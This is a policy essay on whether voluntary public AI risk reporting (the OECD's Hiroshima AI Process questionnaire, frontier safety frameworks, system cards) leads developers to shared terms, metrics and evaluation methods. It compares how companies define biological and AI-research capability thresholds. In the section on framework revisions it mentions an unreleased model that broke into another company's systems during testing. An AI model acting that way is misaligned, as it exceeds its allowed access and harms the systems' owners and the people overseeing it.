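# Can voluntary public reporting on AI risk management lead companies to shared terms and evaluation definitions?

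## What AI companies report and what convergence would mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish accounts of how they look for, test for and try to limit dangers in their systems. This public reporting is voluntary when no law requires it. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of it, but companies still choose most of their own terms, measures and tests.

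That freedom makes reports hard to compare. A hospital or ministry reading two reports needs to know whether they differ because the systems differ or only because the companies describe them differently. One hope is that companies will read one another's reports and gradually adopt a common language. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from two Washington policy organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, that public reporting can help organisations "converge on shared terminology, definitions, and evaluations". Convergence means that different organisations come to use the same terms, metrics (defined quantities, each with a unit and rules for counting) or test methods over time.

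### Four kinds of document

The main international example of organisation-wide reporting comes from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 governments began in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs its voluntary questionnaire and publishes the answers, which business customers, researchers and policymakers may all want to read. The first question is how the organisation classifies AI risks. OpenAI replied in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it sorts risks by type, such as compliance, security or reputation, and weighs each by likelihood and impact. Anthropic's reply in its own *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one sentence referring readers to a page on its website. The OECD does not check submissions before it posts them. Its list for 2026 had 35 entries by late November, including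 Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Developers write these policies for both their own staff and outsiders; Anthropic has described its version as an internal guidebook and a model for industry-wide standards. The policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given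 only a high-level goal.

A system card describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's own teams run most of the tests, and outside testers contribute some. Cards can be long, and their readers are mainly researchers and customers willing to work through them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. Its section on biological and chemical weapons uses two thresholds. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, the ability to stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. OpenAI puts a short summary before its long card. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra begins with the finding that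 the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Cards can also change after release. Nineteen days after the launch, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added results from the new versions in an appendix.

Finance and legal staff write the risk section of an annual report for investors. US securities law requires listed companies to describe their material risks, so only what a company adds beyond that is voluntary. In a typical paragraph, the company warns that faulty or misused AI could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or a damaged reputation. These entries cover risks to the company's business and seldom include test results.

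These types of document overlap. Anthropic, for instance, publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together, and updates them in its system cards. Anyone looking for convergence therefore has to first make sure they are comparing the same type of document, such as one company's system card with another's.

### From publishing to agreeing

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports from the first HAIP cycle, collected 110 survey responses and held interviews. They did not set out to test their statement about convergence, and they had no earlier cycle to compare with the first. They also urged the framework's organisers to spell out its theory of change, meaning how reporting is supposed to lead to results. In the outline they sketched, companies examine themselves, compare their practices with those of others and gradually improve, which opens a path to shared standards.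 The causal chain would be that companies publish reports and read each other's, outsiders compare them, and the companies adjust.

AI companies do publish, and at least the largest developers read what others publish. Anthropic takes most of the figures for rival models in its system card from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, and OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* notes that preparing a submission helps a company benchmark itself against its peers.

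Outsiders also compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers from A+ to F and ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do). A company seeking a higher grade therefore has a reason to run more tests, but no particular reason to run the same ones as other companies.

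The claim depends on the last step, adjustment. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe it concretely in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*: a developer learns from others' reports of a new capability or risk and revises its own safety policy. But they propose a different channel, in which developers send safety information to governments and to one another, and only those who contribute receive any. Public reports usually contain less detail, as Bogen and colleagues point out, so a rival has less to copy. A developer could also revise its policy in response to another company's report without adopting that company's definitions.

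### One sentence, three disagreements

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each publish "tested for biological misuse risk, below threshold". They may still disagree over words, metrics or evaluation methods, so a reader who takes the two systems to be about equally safe could be wrong. Each row of the table assumes that A and B already agree on the rows above it.

| Level | What A means | What B means |
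|---|---|---|
| Words | Helping a novice to make a known weapon | Replacing a top specialist in developing a new one |
| Metric | Share of virology tasks completed; threshold 0.80 | Experts' rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4; threshold 3 |
| Evaluation method | One attempt, no web search, safeguards on | Ten attempts, web search, safeguards off |

This disagreement over words already exists within one real document. A's meaning is close to Anthropic's CB-1 and B's is close to CB-2, so for Mythos 5.1 the sentence would be true in B's sense and false in A's. A common form does not remove the ambiguity. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0*, the questionnaire in use since May 2026, includes a box that A and B can both tick, for organisations that attach extra safeguards to dangerous capability thresholds. Only their answers to the free-text question that follows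 would show that their thresholds differ.

Even if A and B agreed on the novice and the known weapon, their metrics could still lead to different verdicts. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1 in both of the ways shown in the table. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Biology experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model gave it a median rating of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. The model is above the threshold by A's metric and below it by B's. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so a company that may choose which one to publish also has some choice over the verdict.

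Suppose, finally, that both report the share of tasks completed. Their procedures could still differ, including in elicitation, which is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompting and repeated attempts. Anthropic took several of its biological scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. Smaller changes in procedure can also affect scores. When the company updated how it runs a test of virology knowledge, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers these shifts too small to mean anything about danger, which is probably right, but a developer with a threshold of 0.57 would have had to change its verdict on both models.

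Two companies may also take the same test from the same outside supplier and run it identically, but set different score thresholds or give the result different names.

### Comparable is not the same as uniform

Two reports are comparable at a given time if a reader can tell whether a difference between them reflects a real difference in what they describe. Reporting is uniform if everyone follows the same rule. Convergence is a process over time, and it may lead to comparability, uniformity, or neither.

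A's and B's reports can be comparable without being uniform. If A allows one attempt per task and B allows ten, readers can still compare their scores as long as B also publishes its first-attempt score under the same conditions as A's. If both companies only tick a box, their answers are uniform but readers can't compare them. Accountants have long made this distinction, because a rule that makes unlike businesses look alike gives investors less information.

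Uniform reporting does harm when it locks in a poor measure. One of Anthropic's biological tests examines whether a model can design DNA fragments that pass the screening of companies that make DNA to order and still assemble into a working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grading can reject valid approaches and accept useless ones, so the company now doubts that a good score is strong evidence that the design would work. If a reporting template (a fixed set of fields that every company fills in) had made the test compulsory a year earlier, every developer would now be publishing scores from it. Readers would rank companies by those doubtful scores, and companies would have a reason to raise them.

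Good tests can also become less useful over time. A test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign gave a result that Anthropic called inconclusive, partly because the test appears saturated, with scores so near the top that it hardly separates one model from the next. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. But if a company changes its tests every year, nobody can follow a trend. Bogen and colleagues suggest a stable core of questions with parts that the organisers can update. For AI in 2026, it seems safer to settle definitions early than to settle tests early, because a definition of "novice" will probably stay useful longer than any particular set of virology questions.

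### Two ways to measure convergence

A researcher can measure how similar two companies' reporting is by dividing the number of indicators both report by the number that at least one reports. If company A reports 8 indicators, company B reports 10 and 6 appear in both lists, the lists contain 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 different indicators, so the overlap is 6/12 = 0.5. The overlap is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For a larger group, the researcher averages the overlap across all pairs of companies.

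The overlap depends heavily on whether the researcher compares indicators, metrics or evaluation methods. The six shared indicators give an overlap of 0.5. If the companies use the same metric for only three of them, and the other three count as different, the overlap falls to 3/15 = 0.2. If only one of the six also uses the same evaluation method, it falls to 1/17, or about 0.06. The overlap can also rise because a company discloses less. If B stops publishing the four indicators that A lacks, the overlap in indicators rises to 6/8 = 0.75, even though the public has less information.

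The other measure is the spread of results when several organisations measure the same object. For example, three testers might examine one model for biological misuse and report 0.55, 0.70 and 0.82, then test it again a year later and get 0.66, 0.70 and 0.71. The average is 0.69 both times, but the range has shrunk from 0.27 to 0.05, which suggests that their methods have moved closer together. The object has to stay the same because, if each company tests its own model, the gap between their results mixes differences between models with differences between methods. Most system cards report companies' tests of their own models.

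Testers who use the same scale can still disagree widely. Two of the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0. Close agreement would not prove the ratings correct either, because testers who share a faulty method can all reach the same wrong result.

### Whether reporting was the cause

If overlap rises and spread falls, companies may have read each other's reports and adjusted their own. But other causes could also make the reports more alike, even if no company read a competitor's. Companies may have responded to the same law. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, found wide variation among the first HAIP reports but a common emphasis on EU legislation. Companies may also have borrowed from the same sample text, such as *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, an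 organisation that tests AI models, wrote from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. Or they may have bought tests from the same specialists.

To separate these causes, a researcher needs companies that faced the same laws and templates but did not report. Suppose average overlap rises from 0.50 to 0.70 among reporting companies and from 0.40 to 0.55 among similar companies that did not report. Reporting might then explain the 0.05 difference between the gains of 0.20 and 0.15, provided that overlap would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups. Candidates for such a comparison exist. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the HAIP questionnaire answered it in the first cycle, according to Bogen and colleagues. The Canadian developer Cohere first appears in the OECD's list in October 2026, a year and a half after OpenAI and Anthropic.

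The comparison would still be rough. Companies that volunteer may have been more alike from the start, and the definitions used by those that don't are hard to observe unless they appear in other documents. Companies that never file a report can also read the public ones, so reporting could influence definitions in both groups, and the comparison would miss part of its effect.

Dated changes in wording can help show whether public reporting leads companies to converge. Suppose that B sets its biological threshold at an unusual figure, 0.57, and publishes its reasons. A year later, A moves its own threshold on the same test from 0.80 to 0.57, before any law, template or test supplier has proposed that number. That revision would be better evidence that reporting caused the convergence than a general rise in overlap.

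## How a common questionnaire shapes the answers

Dozens of organisations have answered the HAIP framework's common questionnaire, and the OECD now has two rounds of answers to compare for signs of convergence. The OECD rewrote the questions between the rounds, so if the second set of answers looks more alike than the first, the new form may be the reason, even if companies learned nothing from one another.

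### From 11 actions to 39 questions

G7 ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in December 2023. Its 11 actions include managing risks, reporting publicly and helping to develop technical standards. In March 2024 the G7 committed to finding a way to monitor whether organisations apply the code. The OECD responded with a questionnaire, which it piloted that summer and opened to everyone eligible in February 2025.

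The first version had 39 questions under seven themes, with two to eight questions in each. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* does not match themes to actions one to one. The theme of risk identification and evaluation alone covers actions 1, 4, 6 and 10, so a reader who wants to know how a company carries out one action has to combine several replies.

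An organisation that files a report attests that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and is supposed to file again within 12 months. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links open. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD may delist an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, but it would normally have to learn of the mismatch from someone else.

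The OECD then publishes the reports, analyses them and revises the questions. Companies can influence each other's terms by reading one another's reports, as the convergence claim supposes. They can also do so through the questionnaire, because the OECD can take a practice it notices in several reports and add it to the next form, which every later filer will see.

### What came back in the first cycle

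Sources count 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports in the first cycle, and the dates in the OECD's list explain why. Nineteen organisations had filed by late April 2025. TELUS Digital followed in May, and the OECD analysed those 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA filed in October and November, bringing the total to the 24 that Bogen and colleagues read. Infosys filed the year's 25th report on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes all 25 as analysed in the September report, but five were filed after it was published.

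The 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and length had little to do with company size. The appendix to Bogen and colleagues' study lists 60 pages from Microsoft, 30 from OpenAI, 10 from Anthropic and 9 from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents.

The reports also differed in scope and in the role each organisation wrote from. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined company policy with documentation of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use, while the other ten mixed the two roles or took another approach. Of the 276 possible pairs among the 24 reports, only 123 (45%) have the same scope, even if all ten combined reports count as alike.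 In the other pairs, answers may differ only because one company was describing a model and the other a policy.

Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, according to Bogen and colleagues. OpenAI's answer on metrics is typical of the better replies. It lists several, such as how often the company's systems flag an output and how much performance differs between demographic groups, but gives no values or rules for counting. Another company could therefore use the same metric names and still measure something different.

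These findings are fairly solid because they come from reading the reports, although classifying reports as "hybrid" required judgment. The survey is weaker evidence. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and about half of the 110 knew of the framework but not in detail. Brookings discloses that it receives general donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports.

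One survey question came close to testing the convergence claim by asking whether other organisations' reports were useful for shaping a company's own AI policies. The study gives no count of the answers, but it states that organisations see the reports as a resource for understanding how others manage risk. It also mentions "shared language" as a benefit of filing, meaning language shared within a company. Some participants likewise told the OECD that the exercise improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is a real benefit and perhaps a precondition for agreeing on terms with outsiders, but a company whose lawyers and engineers agree on a definition of "incident" may still be the only one using that definition.

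### Why the same questions got such different answers

Interviews with the companies explain part of the variation. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) covers 11 of the first filers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and seven Japanese companies. Interviewees had been unsure whether a question was about a particular AI system or the company's policies, whether to answer as a developer, a provider or both, and who would read the report. The researchers, from three Japanese universities, identified five possible audiences, from G7 officials to the company's own employees. A company writing for regulators will probably describe the same test differently from one writing for job applicants.

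The OECD deliberately left the form open. A strict questionnaire written for developers of the largest models would have been useless to the Korean preparatory school that filed, or to TELUS Digital, which marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. But the open form made the reports harder to compare. Hersey also attributed the wide variation among the early reports partly to the form's lack of structure.

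The wording of the questions made things worse because many asked "Does your organization do X?", which let companies say that they did X without explaining how. On privacy, for example, they tended to confirm that they had policies but gave little detail about them. Most companies also didn't separate practices in place from those they were planning or piloting.

Developers with the most published material sometimes write very little in the form itself. In 33 of its 39 answers, Anthropic did little more than refer readers to other pages, mostly on its website. Anthropic stated that it updates those pages with each new model, so the links may no longer show what the company was reporting in April 2025. This matters for convergence because researchers can't tell whether definitions have changed without knowing what they were. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the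 form, even if they have to copy and paste.

Some changes could probably make reports easier to compare without reducing participation. Requiring metrics may not be one of them, since a small company might drop out if it had to report error rates. But some of the questionnaire's openness helped neither companies nor readers. Stakeholders told Bogen and colleagues that having to decide what to include, and how to present it, could put companies off filing. The OECD could ask each organisation to state at the top whether it was describing a model or a company, and in which role. That would be unlikely to lose anyone, and readers would know which reports they could compare. Providing examples of good answers, as both research teams suggested, would also put off few companies.

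### A glossary and the fear of ranking

Ema and colleagues recommended a shared glossary of key terms. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, also recommended one, to help participants interpret the questions in the same way. A glossary would address the simplest of the three disagreements described earlier, the one over words. For example, it could settle what "incident" means without settling how to count incidents or how to test for the faults that cause them.

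Participants strongly objected to ranking, however, because it could penalise honesty and deter others from taking part, the OECD reported. For example, if one company looks hard for failures and reports five, while another barely looks and reports none, a ranking by number of failures would put the careless company first. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) stated the objection more narrowly in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, an update a month after their first account. They wrote that many companies oppose scores that ignore differences between business models. By then the researchers had added Anthropic to their interviews, for a total of 12 organisations.

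The objection is reasonable when companies count different things, but it is much weaker once they report the same quantity under the same rules, because the careful company can then show that it ran more tests. Comparable reports are also easier to rank, though, so companies that don't want to be ranked have a reason to be wary of the rules that would make rankings fairer. Ema and colleagues nevertheless list better comparability as a shared goal, alongside flexibility.

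A ban on ranking also wouldn't suit every filer. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with better practices than its peers gains little reputation from reporting if outsiders can't see the difference. The OECD can decline to rank the reports, but they are public, so it can't stop others from ranking them. The Future of Life Institute already grades developers on what they disclose.

### What version 2.0 changed

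The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries.

| | Version 1, February 2025 | Version 2.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | Almost entirely free text | Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text |
| Roles | The same questions for everyone | Separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers |
| Tools and metrics | Organisations describe or link to their own | Organisations can also cite entries in an OECD catalogue, or add to it |
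| AI agents | No dedicated questions | Questions on risks and controls specific to agents |

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with some independence. The changes address several of the complaints from the first cycle, and the separate tracks should help most with the confusion over roles. However, the updates that the OECD (2026) announced do not include a glossary. The tick-boxes partly make up for this by showing every filer the same names for the same practices, but names alone do not define those practices.

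One of the new boxes may have come from companies' own reports. The review of the 2025 reports noted that organisations building highly capable models had set capability thresholds, and the 2026 questionnaire has a box for them. If the review prompted the box, then a few developers' reports led the OECD to ask every later filer about thresholds, including companies that never read those reports. But the OECD also had other sources, including the EU's rules for AI, which the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* compares with version 2.0.

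The catalogue, an online collection of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, could do more than the boxes to align evaluation methods. When two companies cite the same entry, a reader knows that they use the same tool, which a box or a general description would not show. They may still run it with different settings, and because organisations can contribute their own tools, the catalogue may offer more choices instead of fewer. But the OECD could measure convergence with little effort by counting how many organisations cite each entry and repeating the count a year later.

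### One question in both versions

A common language would have to appear first in the answers to version 1's opening question, on classifying risks. OpenAI replied with three schemes. The first, mentioned earlier, sorts risks by type, likelihood and impact, then classes each as acceptable, needing mitigation or unacceptable. The second rates a model's dangerous capabilities on a scorecard, where "High" means that safeguards must be in place before release and "Critical" means that they must be in place before further development. The third lists eight areas of concern, from misuse to privacy. Since Anthropic only pointed to its website, a reader could not tell from the form alone whether the two companies agreed on anything, or even whether Anthropic had capability thresholds.

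Based on their published policies, OpenAI and Anthropic could both truthfully tick the box for capability thresholds in version 2.0. Readers would see immediately that both companies have thresholds, which is an improvement. But, as with companies A and B earlier, the same tick can cover different thresholds, in this case OpenAI's "Critical" in cybersecurity and Anthropic's CB-2 in biology.

The tick therefore shows only that both companies accept the OECD's description as covering what they do. They may still do different things, and they might not have chosen that description themselves. If they agreed on the practice, their free-text answers would give matching details, such as the ability that defines the threshold, the test that measures it and what the company must do when a model crosses the threshold.

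Version 1 had one question that worked like a checkbox. It asked whether companies use incident reports, including those of other organisations, to help identify risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each answered only "yes". This pair would score 1 on the question by the overlap measure, but the answers don't show what either company counts as an incident, how many reports it receives or whether it has ever changed anything as a result. Version 2.0 improves on this format by adding space for free text next to the checkboxes, provided that companies use it.

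### The 31 reports of summer 2026

The first results from version 2.0 show that the two kinds of answer can differ widely. In *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, the OECD explained that the new format lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The OECD had received 31 reports between June and September.

Of those 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. That figure covers very different activities, from a handful of internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they address agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime.

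Only eight describe assessments of the whole system. These cover the model, the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to and the setting in which it works. This matters because a model that is harmless on its own can do damage if someone gives it access to a payment system. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees that checks what each AI tool could do without human action, so the approach doesn't require a large safety team.

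Twenty organisations fall into the broad category, which makes 190 pairs that appear to agree. If all eight organisations with system-level assessments are among those 20, they make up 28 of the pairs, or 15%. The OECD's count supports agreement on the general approach only for these 28 pairs, and even these eight organisations may use different tests and scores. For the other 162 pairs, the figures give no reason to think that the two organisations assess agents in the same way. Some may do so without having described it, since a missing description is only weak evidence that a practice is absent.

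The eight cannot yet be called a case of convergence, because version 1 had no questions about agents and so provides no earlier figure for comparison. The organisations may also have taken the approach from ordinary security work, where experts have long examined how the parts of a system interact. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

### Who filed, and what they could have read

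Most of the leading Western developers took part in 2026. More than 50 organisations had pledged to file when version 2.0 was launched, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere did so. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but also filed. Google, which had reported in 2025, appears to have filed again. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank had pledged new reports, but none had appeared by the end of November. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer has filed in either year. Any common vocabulary the framework produces will therefore leave out some of the most important developers.

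At least 15 of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again in 2026, but the membership of the group has changed. Nine of the 31 organisations in the OECD's analysis are French, while none of the 2025 filers was. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, which may explain the increase. The newcomers could make the average 2026 report differ from the average 2025 report even if no returning company changed its wording. The new form could also cause a difference. Comparing the repeat filers' free-text answers would avoid the effect of the newcomers and reduce the effect of the new form.

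The OECD's list gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date of all 31 reports, so none of these organisations could have read another's answers to version 2.0 on the site before filing its own. They could have read the 2025 reports, as well as system cards and safety frameworks, but any agreement in their answers to the new questions on agents did not come from reading each other's answers. Similarly, the OECD released the first 19 reports together in spring 2025, and only the six organisations that filed later that year could study them first. Organisations can thus learn directly from each other's HAIP reports about once a year, which is slow in a field where developers release new models every few weeks.

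### Practices without risks

Version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire does not require a company to state which AI risks it faces, or which of its safeguards is meant to deal with which risk. In *Unmitigated?*, a survey of what 200 of the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) credit the new version with more structure, questions suited to each role and indicative thresholds for systemic risks. One question invites organisations to describe settings in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But Saeri and colleagues argue that a company could still complete the form without naming a single risk of its own.

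Suppose two companies both report red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. One tests whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the other tests whether its customer-service assistant leaks personal data. Both reports are true and fall in the same category, but they can't be meaningfully compared. If the questionnaire required companies to list the risk next to each safeguard, readers would see the difference. Companies would also need common names for the risks, so this requirement could do more to push them toward shared terms than a glossary they are free to ignore.

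Saeri and colleagues point to a precedent in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to list every control in the standard and justify including or excluding each one. A similar table of risks and safeguards would lengthen the OECD's form, which the OECD has just shortened to attract small companies. But the OECD could ask for the table only in the track for model developers, so that organisations like the preparatory school would not have to complete it.

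## How companies copy one another's safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are a better place than the OECD's questionnaire to look for companies adopting one another's terms. Companies begin these frameworks by naming specific severe risks, which the questionnaire does not require. They have also been revising the frameworks since 2023, before the questionnaire existed.

Many of the frameworks look alike. The best-known explanation of why organisations become alike is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, which gives three reasons. Organisations yield to pressure from those they depend on, such as governments and large customers. When they are unsure what works, they copy others that seem successful. Their professional staff share training and move between employers, bringing the same ideas of good practice. DiMaggio and Powell added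 that organisations can become alike in these ways without getting better at their work.

All of this could apply to AI developers. They need governments' goodwill, they don't yet know how to measure most of the dangers, and the people who write their frameworks belong to a small community. But only copying fits well with the claim that public reporting leads companies to converge, because copying depends on companies reading what others publish.

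### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed the basic design, built on capability thresholds, in 2023. Anthropic published the first such framework that September, and OpenAI published the second in December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, according to its *Frontier safety* page.

Four days later an AI summit opened in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and to explain how they would stay within them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not stay within those thresholds. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

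The deadline seems to have worked, at least in part. Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its framework six days before the Paris summit opened, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks the same month. The latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that the number of signatories had grown to 20 by December 2025, and that 12 of them had published a framework.

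The leading developers have kept rewriting their safety frameworks. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July; Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind moved to version 3.1 in April. OpenAI kept the framework it had revised in April 2025 and added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. In August it announced that it was rewriting the older framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced that decision to the Astra model, which might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and to an unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during testing.

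### Nine shared elements

METR compares the twelve frameworks on nine elements. It drew up the list in 2024 from what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common, so these three have all nine almost by definition. The better test of copying is how many elements the other nine companies adopted.

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Of the nine later companies |
|---|---|---|
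| Safeguards when releasing a model | 12 | 9 |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 | 9 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | 9 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | 6 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | 4 |

The later companies' frameworks include 62 of a possible 81 elements (nine for each company), or 77%. Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have all nine, while Cohere has four. The frameworks' average overlap, by the measure described earlier, is 0.66, which is high for documents that no law required when most of the companies wrote them.

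The commitments missing from some frameworks are the more demanding ones. Every company described safeguards and promised updates, which commits it to little. Fewer set conditions for halting development, which could force them to abandon a model, or promised tests that draw out everything a model can do, which could give them worse results to report.

The companies also chose similar risks to cover. Eleven of the twelve name biological or chemical weapons, and most name cyberattacks. Six cover automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of other models. Cohere again differs from the rest. Its framework covers malware, material that exploits children, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, which are closer to the everyday concerns of its business customers.

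The timing of tests varies more than the table suggests. Developers typically test before release, and many also test during training or afterwards. Anthropic first promised tests at least every three months, then lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had missed the three-month deadline by three days to improve its testing, and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. Two companies that both have a rule on timing can therefore catch a new danger months apart.

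### Four thresholds for biological weapons

A shared heading is most useful if the thresholds under it mean the same thing. The table gives four developers' thresholds for helping people make weapons that already exist. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The other two developers' wording comes from the versions METR quotes, which for Google DeepMind is version 3.0 (September 2025). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

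| Developer and threshold | What the model can do | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | None stated | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, stronger security |
| OpenAI: High | Give novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Security during development and safeguards before release |
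| Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | The same actors without generative AI | Review of the safety case before release |
| Microsoft: High | Help someone with a science education to make a known weapon, or an expert to make a new one | None stated | Decisions on safeguards and release |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are similar in that both describe a person with some technical background and a known kind of weapon. As worded, though, OpenAI's threshold covers any known threat, while Anthropic's requires the potential for catastrophic damage. A model that made it easier to produce a weapon that would harm only a few people might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

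The baseline can matter more than the description of the person. Suppose a new model gives a beginner as much help as free chatbots already do. Compared with the tools of 2021, that help is large, and the model may be above OpenAI's threshold. A company that compared the model with today's tools would find no extra help, and could keep finding none as each release became part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI avoids this by fixing its baseline at 2021. Google DeepMind excludes generative AI from the comparison, which has a similar effect because few people had access to it in 2021. The two baselines probably lead to the same verdict in most cases, even though they share no wording.

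The developers also use the same word for different levels. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it makes a known weapon much easier for someone with few skills to make. OpenAI would rate that model "High", because it reserves "Critical" for models that either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole production process without human help. Google DeepMind calls all its main thresholds "critical capability levels", including the one in the table, which most resembles OpenAI's "High". "Below critical" would therefore mean something different to a hospital or ministry in each company's report.

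Anthropic's separate threshold for new weapons, CB-2, defines several of its terms: the scarce specialists number perhaps hundreds, the team using the model has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the comparison is with the best AI models of 2023. Few definitions in any of the frameworks are this precise. But the 2023 comparison still differs from the 2021 baseline, and the well-funded team differs from OpenAI's single expert. The added precision makes these differences easier to see but doesn't remove them.

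### Measuring the speed of AI research

Thresholds for automated AI research are newer and differ more between companies. This table includes Amazon instead of Microsoft because Microsoft treats AI research as part of a wider category, "advanced autonomy".

| Developer and threshold | What the model can do | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D in key domains | Replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Progress without much help from AI | Security research, logs of all critical development work, externally reviewed risk reports |
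| OpenAI: High | Match the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation's progress in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind: machine-learning R&D levels | Substantially accelerate AI progress, or automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Historical rates of progress; the cost of the team | Review of the safety case, including before large-scale internal use |
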